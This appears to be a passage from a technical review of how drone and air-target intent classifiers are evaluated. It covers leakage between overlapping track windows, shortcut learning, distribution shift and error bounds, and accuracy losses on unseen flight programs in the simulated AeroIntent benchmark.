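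The highest score is partly luck. A network with a true accuracy of 89 per cent, tested on 200 separate sets of 2,000 samples, would produce scores with a standard deviation of √(0.89 × 0.11 / 2,000), or about 0.7 points. The best of the 200 would on average be almost two points above its true accuracy. Teng and colleagues used the same 2,000 samples every time, and the network changes little from one epoch to the next, so their scores are correlated and the excess is probably smaller. It may still matter for the paper's comparisons, several of which depend on differences of two or three points, although the rival networks' scores were selected in the same way.

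The automated search for network sizes may also have inflated the reported accuracy. It ran 30 candidates for up to 20 rounds, or about 600 trials, to find the lowest error rate. Teng and colleagues do not say which samples they used to calculate that error, and they list only a training set and a test set.

Cao and colleagues chose their training algorithm, batch size and learning rate by comparing accuracy on the test set. Their deep network alone then reached 97.82 per cent, with 46 errors in 2,112 samples. Adding the knowledge graph raised this to 98.48 per cent, or 32 errors, an improvement of 14 samples. Niu and colleagues' search ranges allow 288 combinations of parameters, and they list results for 13 settings. Their headline figure of 98.25 per cent is the best of the 13, and the lowest is 98.04 per cent. The difference is about seven test samples, so choosing among these settings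 added very little.

The usual remedy is a third set of samples, the validation set, which researchers use to make every choice before using the test set once at the end. Chen and colleagues and Fraser and colleagues both had one. A validation set keeps researchers from picking a lucky test score, but it doesn't fix wrong labels or test flights that closely resemble the training flights.

### Eleven shared frames

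*Leakage* occurs when training gives a network information about the test answers that it would not have in service. It can easily happen by accident when samples are cut from a continuous track.

Under Teng and colleagues' formula, a simulated flight of 500 frames gives 489 overlapping 12-frame windows. Each window from the middle of the flight has two neighbours, one starting a frame earlier and one a frame later. If each window is assigned at random, with a probability of 80 per cent for the training set and 20 per cent for the test set, the chance that both neighbours of a test window are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. In the other 96 per cent of cases, the network has trained on at least one window that shares 11 of the test window's 12 frames.

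Windows further away also overlap, by 10 frames, then nine, and so on. The test window shares at least one frame with 22 other windows, and the chance that none of them is in the training set is 0.2²², or less than one in a million billion. With frames half a second apart, a typical test window is a training window shifted by half a second. The two nearly always have the same label, since an aircraft's intent seldom changes from one frame to the next.

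A program could score very well on such a test without learning anything about tactics, by storing every training window and copying the label of the one closest to each test window. For a new flight, it would have no near-copy stored. Large neural networks can memorise too, and a high score on this kind of test does not show whether a network has memorised flights or learned what attacks have in common.

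Dividing the flights between training and testing before cutting them into windows prevents any test window from sharing a frame with a training window. With 100 flights, 80 might go to training and 20 to testing. The test sample then looks smaller, because although those 20 flights might yield almost 10,000 windows, they contain only 20 separate examples of somebody carrying out an intent.

Su and Zhang measured how much near-copies can raise accuracy. They used 174 AeroIntent sequences from the park scene, in which each of the 22 flight programs appears with eight combinations of aircraft and payload. Their classifier received 15 numbers describing how the box around the drone moved in the camera image. It identified the intent correctly 94.3 per cent of the time when the training set included other versions of the same program, and 40.8 per cent when it included none. A second classifier,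 given the same 15 numbers, identified the exact program 93.7 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent for guessing. Each program has only one intent, so recognising the program is enough to determine the intent.

Su and Zhang also held out one combination of aircraft and payload at a time, and accuracy stayed at 94.3 per cent. Although the held-out combination was new to the network, the training set still contained the other seven versions of every flight path. A split prevents leakage only if all samples that share a common source, in this case a flight path, are kept together in either the training set or the test set.

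### Who keeps flights apart

Chen and colleagues, like Su and Zhang, report tests on programs that were not used in training, which is stricter than only keeping the training and test flights separate. But in each run, Chen and colleagues' 225 test sequences come from only one program per intent, so all 45 strike examples follow the same program, with different scenery and aircraft. Although they average the results over three random selections of programs, a single unusual program can still change the score for its class substantially.

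Teng and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and Fraser and colleagues do not say whether they kept all the samples from one flight on the same side of the train-test split. This omission does not show that the data leaked. A random split of Cao and colleagues' data would be sound if every sample came from a separate simulated engagement.

Teng and colleagues' description offers some evidence that they limited the overlap between training and test data. For the forecasting module, they split the data 8 to 2 before constructing the samples. If they cut each recording in two at that point and did the same for intent recognition, hardly any test windows would share frames with training windows, although the beginning and end of one flight could still be on opposite sides of the split. They also list rescaling the features before the split, so the smallest and largest values come from the training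 and test data together. This probably has little effect on the accuracy, but it guarantees that no test value lies outside the range from 0 to 1, whereas values in service can.

### Fourteen tracks from one flight

Fraser and colleagues avoided two of the problems with simulated combat by using real drone flights and labelling them by their actual missions. The four classes are perimeter inspection or surveillance, point-to-point transit, package delivery, and mapping. The team collected fewer than 400 flights from open data sets and flew some more with a small DJI drone to add to two of the classes.

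They then converted the drones' GPS and inertial recordings into simulated radar tracks. For each flight, they placed a simulated radar at seven locations and added noise at two levels, producing up to 14 versions. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position and velocity from noisy measurements, turned the simulated measurements into a track with one point per second. The network received windows of 8, 16, 32 or 64 points.

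This is a sensible way to teach a network that the radar's position does not matter, but it creates no new missions. Fourteen versions of one delivery all have the same route, the same pilot or autopilot, and the same wind. If the team split the versions at random, nearly every test track would have had another version of the same flight in the training set.

The accuracy of 97.8 per cent is an average over the four window lengths, from 95.9 per cent with 8 seconds of track to 99.0 per cent with 64. The average on the validation set was 94.5 per cent, although one would expect it to be higher than on the test set because the team had tuned the network on the validation set. The most likely explanation is that the test set happened to contain easier flights. If a fifth of the flights were in the test set, that would be fewer than 80, and each would account for more than one percentage point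 of the accuracy. The three-point gap between the two sets is therefore a better indication of the uncertainty than the decimal places in the reported accuracy.

The result is evidence that a network can use plausible radar tracks to tell ordinary drone jobs apart. Because none of the four classes is hostile, it doesn't directly test whether the network can recognise an attack. The system also has a second output meant to flag unfamiliar flights, which lowered its accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point.

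### Eight numbers against a network

A score is easier to interpret next to that of a very simple method on the same data. Bayizere made this comparison on simulated drone flights. Given 30 seconds of track, a bidirectional LSTM with attention got 94.9 per cent right. A simple method using eight summary statistics for the same 30 seconds got 89.9 per cent right. A summary statistic is one number for a whole stretch of flight, such as an average speed, and it discards the order of events.

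The network roughly halved the errors, which is a worthwhile improvement. But the eight numbers alone provide about 65 of the 70 points by which the network exceeds the chance level of 25 per cent. When Bayizere applied the simple method to full flights instead of 30-second pieces, it separated the simulated intents with up to 100 per cent accuracy. The flights follow patterns that the author wrote for each intent, and these patterns evidently differ in such basic ways that a classifier can separate them without using information about how a manoeuvre unfolds.

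For groups of drones, a simple method using eleven statistics identified the type of coordinated behaviour in 99.5 per cent of simulated cases, compared with 98.5 per cent for a graph neural network. Bayizere reports this as a negative finding. Each network was trained only once, so the one-point difference might not appear again if the training were repeated, but a designer who saw only the 98.5 per cent would have considered the network a success. Both networks clearly outperformed the simple methods when the simulated sensors became noisier.

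Fraser and colleagues ran a similar check by giving the mean and standard deviation of each feature to a random forest, an older method that combines the votes of many decision trees. It classified 92.1 per cent of the test samples correctly, compared with 97.8 per cent for the hybrid network. So on real missions too, a classifier could achieve most of the score without using the order of events. Teng and colleagues and Niu and colleagues compare their systems with other neural networks. The weakest alternative in Teng and colleagues' comparison scored 79.3 per cent, but that does not show how accurate a classifier using a few averages would have been on the same data.

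When a simple baseline scores well, the classes may also differ in something other than what their names suggest. Bayizere found an example in the sound recordings that another part of DroneShield-AI uses to detect drones. The network scored 98.1 per cent, and a classifier using four basic statistics scored 93.3 per cent. The recordings with drones and those without came from different collections, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the collection. Fraser and colleagues also assembled their flights from several sources, one of which contains only flights by a single package-delivery drone. They reduced the risk by removing absolute locations and giving all tracks the same sampling rate. But if most of the deliveries came from that source, their network may have partly learned how that drone flies, and only a test on deliveries by other drones would show how much.

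## Why can a classifier fail when conditions change?

A delivery by an unfamiliar drone is one example of distribution shift. According to *A Novel Air Target Intention Recognition Method Based on Sample Reweighting* (2024), existing deep-learning methods assume that training and test flights come from the same distribution, and their accuracy can fall when they don't. Some of this drop in accuracy is avoidable because it comes from learned patterns that hold only for the training flights. The rest is unavoidable because flights with different purposes can produce the same track.

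### Four ways for flights to change

Let x be a track, in the form the network receives it, and y an intent. Then p(x) is how common each track is, p(y) is how common each intent is, and p(y|x) is the probability of each intent given the track. The probability of any combination of track and intent is

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

where p(x|y) describes how aircraft with a given intent fly.

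In *covariate shift*, the distribution of tracks, p(x), changes, but the probability of each intent given a track, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a classifier trained at a sheltered inland site might be moved to a windy coast, where ragged tracks are more common but any given track is as likely as before to be a delivery. A classifier that had learned p(y|x) perfectly would need no change, but a real one can fail because it had few ragged tracks to learn from.

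In *label shift*, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) was motivated by medical diagnosis, where a disease causes its symptoms, much as a purpose shapes a flight. In aviation, a delivery firm might open a depot nearby and raise deliveries from 10 to 60 per cent of flights. Suppose all other flights are inspections, and a certain pattern appears in 30 per cent of deliveries and 10 per cent of inspections. Before the depot opened, a flight with this pattern had a probability of 0.03/(0.03 + 0.09), or 25 per cent, of being a delivery. Afterwards, the probability is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.04), or 82 per cent. The best label for the pattern has changed from inspection to delivery, even though both kinds of flight are flown as before.

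In *concept shift*, p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that this can occur when people define the classes relative to a frame of reference. "Threat" is such a class. Now that commanders at US bases may treat unauthorised surveillance as a threat in itself, a slow pass along the fence may need a different label than it had in older training data.

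A *new class* is an intent with p(y) = 0 in training and p(y) > 0 in service. For example, a police drone might follow a car past a site whose list of intents contains only transit, delivery and inspection. A closed-set classifier can only choose from that list, so it gets every such flight wrong. If these flights make up 5 per cent of traffic, its accuracy cannot exceed 95 per cent. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) counts new classes as label shift, whereas *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) calls them semantic shift. The latter also notes that new classes are generally harder to detect when they resemble known ones.

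In practice, several of these changes usually occur together. A classifier used in a new country may face new weather, different traffic, different rules and jobs that nobody did at the old site. The distinction still matters because unlabelled flights can reveal that tracks have changed, but not that the same track now indicates a different intent.

### An altitude of 1.37

Covariate shift can push a number outside the range that the network trained on. With the rescaling described earlier and training altitudes of 100 to 11,000 metres, a target at 15,000 metres enters the network as

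(15,000 − 100) / (11,000 − 100) = 14,900 / 10,900 ≈ 1.37

The network still produces a label for an altitude above its training range, but no training example tested how it handles one. The result depends on the network's internal functions. For example, if altitude has a weight of 6 in one gate of a recurrent unit and the other inputs together contribute −3, the gate's value is 0.50 at a scaled altitude of 0.5, 0.95 at 1 (11,000 metres) and 0.99 at 1.37 (15,000 metres). This gate barely distinguishes the two higher altitudes. A linear part of the network would keep increasing its response, giving altitude 37 per cent more influence than it ever had in training. Either response might be right, but training provides no reason to expect it.

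Simple repairs can create new problems. If the software cuts every value above 1 back to 1, altitudes of 11,000 and 15,000 metres both enter the network as 1, so it can't distinguish them. If engineers recompute the scale with 15,000 metres as the new maximum, an aircraft at 11,000 metres enters as 0.73, a value that used to mean about 8,100 metres. The network would then misread flights that it previously handled well, unless the engineers also retrained it.

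Chen and colleagues calculate their scaling from the training flights alone, so their tests can include values outside the training range. A range check would catch the aircraft at 15,000 metres, but it would miss an unfamiliar combination of familiar values, such as a fast aircraft at low altitude when the training set contains only slow aircraft at that altitude and fast ones higher up.

### What theory can promise

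Ideally, a mathematical result would limit how much worse a classifier can get. The best-known attempt is by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Their theorem covers classifiers with two classes, such as "attack" and "not attack". For a classifier h, trained in a source setting S and used in a target setting T, the main result is

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

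The *target error*, on the left, is the share of flights that h gets wrong in the new setting. An ordinary test estimates the *source error* εₛ(h), the share that h gets wrong in the old setting.

The *divergence* d(S, T) measures how different the tracks in the two settings are, counting only differences that this type of classifier can detect. Two classifiers may disagree with each other more often in one setting than in the other. Half the divergence is the largest such difference in disagreement rate, across all pairs of classifiers that the chosen kind of network could become. For example, if two possible networks disagree on 2 per cent of the old flights and 32 per cent of the new ones, half the divergence is at least 0.30. Calculating the divergence requires tracks from both settings but no labels.

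The *best joint error* λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier of this kind could achieve. It is small if one rule works well in both places. Suppose a fifth of the flights at each of two sites are orbits with identical tracks, but the orbits are all inspections at one site and all reconnaissance at the other. A classifier that receives only tracks must get the orbits wrong at one of the sites, so λ is at least 0.20.

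The proof has three steps. First, when h is wrong about a flight in the new setting, either the best joint classifier is also wrong or the two disagree, so h's target error is at most the joint classifier's target error plus their rate of disagreement in the new setting. Second, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement in the old setting plus half the divergence. Third, they can disagree in the old setting only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Together, these steps show that h's target error is at most its source error plus half the divergence plus λ, the sum of the joint classifier's source and target errors. For example, if h's source error is 0.05, half the divergence is 0.10 and λ is 0.04, its target error is at most 0.19, or 19 per cent.

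Real cases seldom give such useful numbers. Suppose that simulated tracks are slightly smoother than real ones. A flexible network could detect this, so two networks could exist that agree on every simulated flight and disagree on every real one. Half the divergence is then 1, and the bound only limits the error to 105 per cent plus λ. The bound is the same even if the smoothness has no effect on the classifier in question.

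Estimating the divergence from a finite sample adds another term to the bound. This term grows with the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that a type of classifier can label in every possible way. A very small intent network has about 39,000 adjustable parameters. If its VC dimension is also about 39,000, which is probably an underestimate, the extra term is about 31 with 12,800 unlabelled samples from each setting. No error rate can exceed 1, so a term this large makes the bound useless. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take nearly three billion samples from each setting.

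The last obstacle is that calculating λ requires labels from the target setting, as Mishra and Liu (2025) point out in *ODD*. With enough of those labels, one could measure the classifier's error directly. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) tries to measure changes in labelling by pairing inputs from the two settings and comparing their label probabilities. This may help once labels from the target setting exist, but it cannot replace them.

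A better theorem could give a tighter bound, so a looser bound is not evidence that a classifier will fail. But any such theorem needs assumptions about the new setting. For example, the same unfamiliar flight pattern could mean inspection in one possible future and reconnaissance in another. If the training flights are identical in both, training produces the same classifier, which must be wrong in one of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes more generally that no method with labels only from the training setting can guarantee low error in both cases. Ben David, Lu and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010) that assuming pure covariate shift is not enough for a guarantee. The tracks in the training and new settings must also be similar, and one classifier must be able to do well in both.

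More practical bounds therefore rely on an assumption that seems reasonable. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on the old data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new. They assume that the first classifier's error rate rises no more from the old data to the new than its rate of disagreement with the critic does. On image benchmarks their bound held almost every time, even where accuracy had dropped by as much as 70 points. The bound might work for changes in weather or equipment, but users have reason to doubt the assumption when an opponent knows the classifier.

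### Shortcuts

The divergence term compares classifiers that agree on familiar flights but disagree on new ones. Such classifiers exist because many different rules can fit the same training set. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions.

The simplest demonstration in "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" used pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way. When the positions changed, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were and not what they looked like. A simulator could create the same problem if it started every attack 20 kilometres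 away and every reconnaissance flight 40 kilometres away, because a classifier could then separate the two by starting distance alone.

Shortcuts also occur in real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. More X-rays from the same hospitals wouldn't necessarily have helped, since they would contain the same clue.

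Su and Zhang found signs of a shortcut in drone intent recognition when they trained a classifier on camera images from AeroIntent. The classifier averages the features of 16 video frames, so the order of the frames, and hence most of the motion, does not affect its answer. It still got 65.5 per cent right on flight programs it had not trained on, and 63.8 per cent with the drone blanked out of every frame. With the drone blanked out, recall rose from 78 to 87 per cent on transit flights but fell from 53 to 33 per cent on strikes.

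If a classifier identifies a drone's intent nearly as well when the drone is blanked out, it is probably relying on the background. However, the blank patch still shows where the drone was and how large it appeared, so the background may not fully explain the result. Su and Zhang also describe this evidence as associational, because they could not change one factor at a time with the public data.

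### Equal scores, different networks

Several rules often fit the training data equally well. Suppose that every reconnaissance drone in the training set flies both slowly and in circles, and no other drone does either. One network might learn to use speed and another to use the shape of the path. Both would score 100 per cent on a test from the same source, but they would classify a fast survey aircraft flying in circles differently. The training data and the test do not determine which of these rules a network learns, a problem called *underspecification*.

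*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect in 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance choices in training. On ordinary test images, the classifiers averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

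Most of the loss in accuracy in that experiment was common to all 50 networks, since the average fell by 56 points and the networks differed from one another by only a few. Underspecification matters more for individual decisions than for average accuracy. Two of the networks gave different answers on 16 per cent of the ordinary images and on 51 per cent of the photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

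D'Amour and colleagues' test on photographs of the retina is a closer parallel to using a new radar. They trained ten networks to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes, again changing only the random seed, and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more between networks on this camera than on the standard test. They also compared two of the networks in detail. The two networks' stated confidence was about equally trustworthy on the familiar cameras, but one's was clearly more trustworthy than the other's on the new camera.

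Published intent classifiers face the same risk. If a team reports the accuracy of one trained network on one simulator, neither the team nor a buyer knows whether another training run with the same score would perform better on real flights. Testing several runs on deliberately changed flights would show how much they differ, but not which one will do best under a change that wasn't tested.

### When two intents share a track

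Even the best possible classifier, trained on unlimited data from exactly the conditions in which it will work, can make mistakes, because a feint succeeds only if it looks like an attack. The lowest possible error depends on how much the tracks of feints and attacks overlap.

Let attacks and feints be equally likely, and let A and F be the distributions of their tracks. Any classifier amounts to a set B of tracks that it labels "attack". It errs on attacks outside B and feints inside it, so its error is

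½[1 − A(B)] + ½F(B) = ½ − ½[A(B) − F(B)]

Here A(B) is the share of attacks whose tracks fall in B, and F(B) is the share of feints. The best classifier chooses B to make A(B) − F(B) as large as possible. That largest difference is the *total variation distance*, TV, which is half the "variation divergence" that Ben-David and colleagues define. The least possible error is therefore

(1 − TV) / 2

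If TV is 0, attacks and feints produce the same distribution of tracks, and no classifier can do better than a coin toss. If TV is 1, their tracks never overlap, and a classifier can separate them without error. If TV is 0.4, as in the invented figures below, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − 0.4)/2, or 30 per cent.

| Type of track | Share of attacks | Share of feints | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|
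| 1 | 60% | 20% | attack |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | either |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | feint |

If the classifier labels type 2 as "attack", it misses 10 per cent of attacks and mistakes 50 per cent of feints for attacks. If it labels type 2 as "feint", it misses 40 per cent of attacks and mistakes 20 per cent of feints for attacks. The average error is 30 per cent either way, but the difference may matter a great deal to a defender. More training data would only improve the classifier's estimates of the shares in the table. It would not remove the overlap, because the overlap is in the flights themselves.

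The formula also implies that a classifier can tell equally common attacks and feints apart 98 per cent of the time only if their TV is at least 0.96. A simulator that allows such a score produces attacks and feints that almost never look alike, which suggests that its feints are poor imitations of attacks.

Researchers can also remove the ambiguity through how they label the data. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) labels a stretch of track as attacking whenever the target points at the defender's aircraft and closes on it, so a convincing feint also counts as an attack. This rule is a reasonable way to recognise a dangerous approach, but it does not test whether the classifier can recognise what the pilot intends.

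### An opponent who adapts

Unlike the wind, an opponent may behave differently depending on which classifier a defender has installed. Xia, Chen and Fang (2023), in *Air Combat Intention Recognition with Incomplete Information*, warn that models built from data have particular trouble when an enemy deliberately misleads them. They knew of no earlier work on detecting intentional deception in air combat.

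Suppose that hostile flights follow two patterns equally often, and that a classifier catches 95 per cent of the first and 55 per cent of the second. Its overall recall is 75 per cent. If the hostile operators notice which flights draw a response and switch entirely to the second pattern, recall falls to 55 per cent, although the classifier and the number of hostile flights have not changed. If the defender retrains the network so that it catches 95 per cent of the second pattern but only 55 per cent of the first, the hostile operators can switch back.

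In the notation of the bound, the target setting T becomes T(h), because it now depends on the classifier h. Replacing h with an improved classifier h′ changes the setting to T(h′), which doesn't exist until someone uses h′. Flights recorded under h can therefore make h′ look better than it will be in use.

This also undermines the assumption behind Rosenfeld and Garg's bound, which they justify by observing that nobody chooses the true labels in response to the classifier. When opponents move hostile flights into patterns that the classifier labels harmless, they change the true labels of those patterns.

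How much an opponent can gain depends partly on how much they know about the classifier. In a simplified mathematical model of a neural network, D'Amour and colleagues chose a small shift in the inputs to harm one trained network as much as possible. That network's error tripled, while the error barely changed for another network that had scored the same on unshifted inputs. With small changes of this kind, an opponent who knows only the general design may therefore do less damage than one who can study the exact network. A feint that exploits a real overlap between intents doesn't require this knowledge, because it would deceive any classifier that uses only the track.

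### What else the defender can use

The least possible error, (1 − TV)/2, depends on the evidence the classifier receives. More evidence often lowers this limit and can never raise it, since an ideal classifier could ignore the addition. For example, a majority vote of three independent observations, each correct 70 per cent of the time, is correct 78 per cent of the time. But consecutive pieces of one track are far from independent, so watching the same steady approach for three times as long may add much less.

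Longer observation helps most when the intents eventually require different behaviour. Xia and colleagues argue that an aircraft must obey certain constraints on its position, speed and other characteristics to achieve a given tactical purpose. An attacker has to get close enough to attack, and a pilot who is only feinting has to break off at some point. In AeroIntent, a strike converges on its target while a probe may approach and then retreat, so the end of the flight can distinguish two tracks that began the same way. But waiting leaves less time to respond. A drone 1,500 metres away approaching at 30 metres per second arrives in 50 seconds, so 20 seconds of extra observation leaves 30 seconds to respond.

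Other sensors can distinguish flights that move identically, for instance if a camera shows what a drone is carrying. Results on AeroIntent suggest that the benefit depends on how the system combines the sensors' data. Chen and colleagues' best system, which uses radar, a camera image and written definitions of the intents, scored about 8 points higher in macro-F1 than the best network using only tracks. A simpler combination of radar and camera scored about 12 points lower than that network. The best system also received extra information about timing and gaps in the radar data, so the camera may not account for all of its lead. A camera also gives a network new shortcuts to learn, such as the scenery in Su and Zhang's experiment.

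Context can settle cases that no sensor can, as advance notice of the border agency's flight might have done at Fort Hancock.

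## How far does accuracy fall on flights unlike the training data?

Researchers have to measure how much accuracy an intent classifier loses on unfamiliar flights, because they can't predict it from theory. The most direct public measurement for drones comes from AeroIntent, the simulated benchmark that Chen and colleagues published in October 2026. The best of their networks that used only radar tracks labelled 67.9 per cent of unfamiliar flights correctly, but it recognised only 3 per cent of the drones probing a boundary. Other simulated tests measure the effects of noise, gaps in the track and short observation. Tests with real radars are few and small, and most are not about intent.

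### Flights from unseen programs

AeroIntent's flights are simulated in the game engine Unreal Engine 5, where a fixed station with a radar and cameras observes a drone near a building. Each of the 990 flights follows one of 22 trajectory programs, and programs with the same intent can differ a great deal. For example, the reconnaissance programs named in Su and Zhang's audit include an orbit, a spiral and a fan-shaped scan. The engine runs every program in a park, mountains and a city, with three airframes that each carry nothing, a box, a bomb, a gun or a missile.

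The simulated radar has a range of only 500 metres, but it makes tracking easier than a real radar would. The simulator identifies which echoes come from the drone, so the track never jumps to a bird or a passing car. The track-only networks receive 30 points from each flight, each with three position coordinates and three velocity components.

Chen and colleagues test the networks three times, retraining them each time. Each test uses 45 flights from one unseen program per intent, so the manoeuvres are new, but the landscapes, airframes, payloads and radar are the same as in training. Moving to a real site would change all of these at once.

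The table gives the average over the three tests, with the standard deviation after the ±. Random guessing would score 20 per cent. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a network with no recurrent layer. AeroMIR is the team's own system, a vision-language model fine-tuned on radar data, computed behaviour features and one camera image.

| Network | Input | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
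| AeroMIR | radar, behaviour features, image | 71.6 ± 5.2 | 69.8 ± 6.4 |
| Attention-TCN-BiGRU | radar | 67.9 ± 5.1 | 62.1 ± 6.0 |
| GRU | radar | 60.0 ± 4.0 | 55.4 ± 3.1 |
| MLP | radar | 58.4 ± 9.3 | 53.6 ± 8.6 |
| Simple radar-camera combination | radar, image | 58.2 ± 10.1 | 50.5 ± 10.9 |
| LSTM | radar | 53.5 ± 11.3 | 50.8 ± 9.1 |
| Behaviour-to-language | radar | 51.7 ± 2.3 | 48.1 ± 4.3 |
| BLAC | radar | 49.8 ± 8.2 | 46.0 ± 5.7 |

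Even the lowest score is well above guessing, so all of these networks learned something that carries over to new manoeuvres. But each network's scores vary widely. The LSTM's three scores have a standard deviation of 11.3 points, which means the highest and lowest are at least 24 points apart, so its accuracy depended heavily on which programs were in the test. AeroMIR's 3.7-point lead in accuracy over Attention-TCN-BiGRU is smaller than the spread in either system's scores.

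### Four probes out of 135

Recall varies widely among the five intents, which the averages don't show. Every intent has the same number of test flights, so accuracy is the average of the five recalls. The recall for escape in the table below is calculated from the accuracy and the other four recalls.

| Intent | Programs in training | Attention-TCN-BiGRU recall | AeroMIR recall |
|---|---|---|---|
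| Reconnaissance | 4 | 99.3% | 71.9% |
| Strike | 3 | 88.9% | 94.1% |
| Transit | 4 | 75.6% | 94.1% |
| Escape | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| Probe | 1 | 3.0% | 24.4% |

Attention-TCN-BiGRU recognised four of the 135 probe flights in the three tests, a recall of 3.0 per cent. All 45 training probes in each test followed a single program, but that alone does not seem to explain the low recall, because the network also trained on only one escape program and recognised 73 per cent of escapes. AeroIntent has two escape programs, one evasive and one high-speed, so the network had to recognise one after training on the other.

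The manoeuvres themselves probably explain the difference. An escaping drone moves away, which sets it apart from most other flights, whereas a probe may start like a strike and end like an escape. Training on more probe programs would probably help but would not remove this overlap.

The harm from misclassifying a probe depends on which label the network gives it. A guard may shoot at a drone that was about to turn back if the probe is labelled a strike, or ignore somebody testing the defences if it is labelled transit. AeroMIR's 24.4 per cent recall on probes is better, but only slightly above the 20 per cent expected from guessing, and AeroMIR missed far more reconnaissance flights than Attention-TCN-BiGRU did. Site operators mainly worried about spying might reasonably prefer the system with the lower overall score. Each recall comes from at most three programs, though, so a different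 set of programs could change this comparison.

### Old scores beside the new ones

Three networks in AeroIntent's comparison are adapted from published designs that had scored much higher on their developers' own data. Niu and colleagues reported 98.25 per cent for BLAC, compared with 49.8 per cent on AeroIntent. *From Behavior to Natural Language* reports about 79 per cent for a design that scored 51.7 per cent on AeroIntent. The network adapted from *Attention-TCN-BiGRU* scored 67.9 per cent on AeroIntent, while its developers had reported about 90 per cent for their simpler BiGRU on simulated air combat.

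BLAC's 48-point drop may have causes other than unfamiliar flights. The original network had 12,800 training samples, and the adaptation had 576. The original's nine features include radar cross-section, radar status and signs of jamming, but the adaptation received only six numbers per point, which included none of these. The lists of intents also differ, and adapting a design can weaken it. Most importantly, Chen and colleagues did not also test the networks on new flights from familiar programs. If the adapted BLAC had scored 90 per cent on such a test, unseen programs would explain most of the drop, but if it had scored 55 per cent, they would explain very little.

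Comparing the networks' rankings within each paper avoids some of these problems, because all the networks in a paper learned from the same flights. On Niu and colleagues' data, BLAC scored about 12 points above both a plain LSTM and a plain GRU. On AeroIntent, it scored about 4 points below the LSTM and 10 below the GRU. Given the spreads, BLAC may not really be worse than the LSTM on unseen programs, but it no longer shows a lead. A buyer who chose BLAC for its lead on familiar flights might therefore see no benefit on new ones.

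### One classifier, two kinds of test

Su and Zhang ran both kinds of test on the same data, but used camera images rather than radar tracks. They used 176 flights from AeroIntent's park scene, covering eight of the 15 combinations of airframe and payload.

| What the classifier used | Familiar programs | Unseen programs | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the box around the drone | 94.3% | 40.8% | 53.5 |
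| Image features, in order (GRU with attention) | 76.1% | 41.5% | 34.6 |
| Image features, averaged over the frames | 84.7% | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| Features from a general video network | 48.3% | 39.2% | 9.1 |

These losses come closest to isolating the effect of an unfamiliar program, because almost nothing else changes between the two tests. They range from 9 to 54 percentage points, so no single figure describes how much accuracy a classifier loses on unfamiliar flights. The classifier that did best on familiar programs lost the most. The one that did best on unseen programs scored nearly as well with the drone blanked out, so its 64.8 per cent is weak evidence that it recognises manoeuvres.

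The losses are also uneven across programs. The classifier that used the box around the drone labelled every flight correctly for five of the 22 unseen programs. Since its overall accuracy was 40.8 per cent, it must have averaged about 23 per cent on the other 17, which is less than the 27.3 per cent it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Accuracy on a new flight pattern can therefore be far above or below the overall figure. Some new patterns look enough like familiar ones that the classifier labels nearly all of them correctly, but it gets others wrong almost every time.

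A comparable pair of tests on AeroIntent's radar tracks would take little work, since the flights already exist. Without those tests, the benchmark measures how well radar classifiers do on new manoeuvres, but not how much of their error comes from the manoeuvres being new.

### Noise, a new site and several changes at once

For DroneShield-AI, Bayizere kept the simulator but changed the conditions of the test flights. The intent network scored 94.9 per cent under familiar conditions. When the layout of the guarded site changed, accuracy fell to 68.9 per cent with the original features, which included the drone's position and its distance from the protected building. A network using these features could learn distances that are typical of one site but misleading at another. With features that do not depend on the site's scale, accuracy under the same change was 89.9 per cent.

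The network led the simple method based on eight summary statistics by 5 points of accuracy under familiar conditions, and by 21.9 points of macro-F1 with noisier measurements. Bayizere attributes this to the network receiving the whole sequence, which lets it average evidence over many moments. One bad measurement can greatly distort a summary statistic such as the highest speed.

Under familiar conditions, the network for groups of drones scored 1 point below the simple method it was compared with, but with noisier measurements it beat that method by 21.8 points of macro-F1. A team that tested only under familiar conditions would have picked the simple method, which performs much worse with a poor sensor.

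When several changes occurred together, both networks fell to between 60 and 62 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Each lost about half of its advantage over guessing. Bayizere is right to warn that a network that loses less accuracy than a simple method may still lose much of it.

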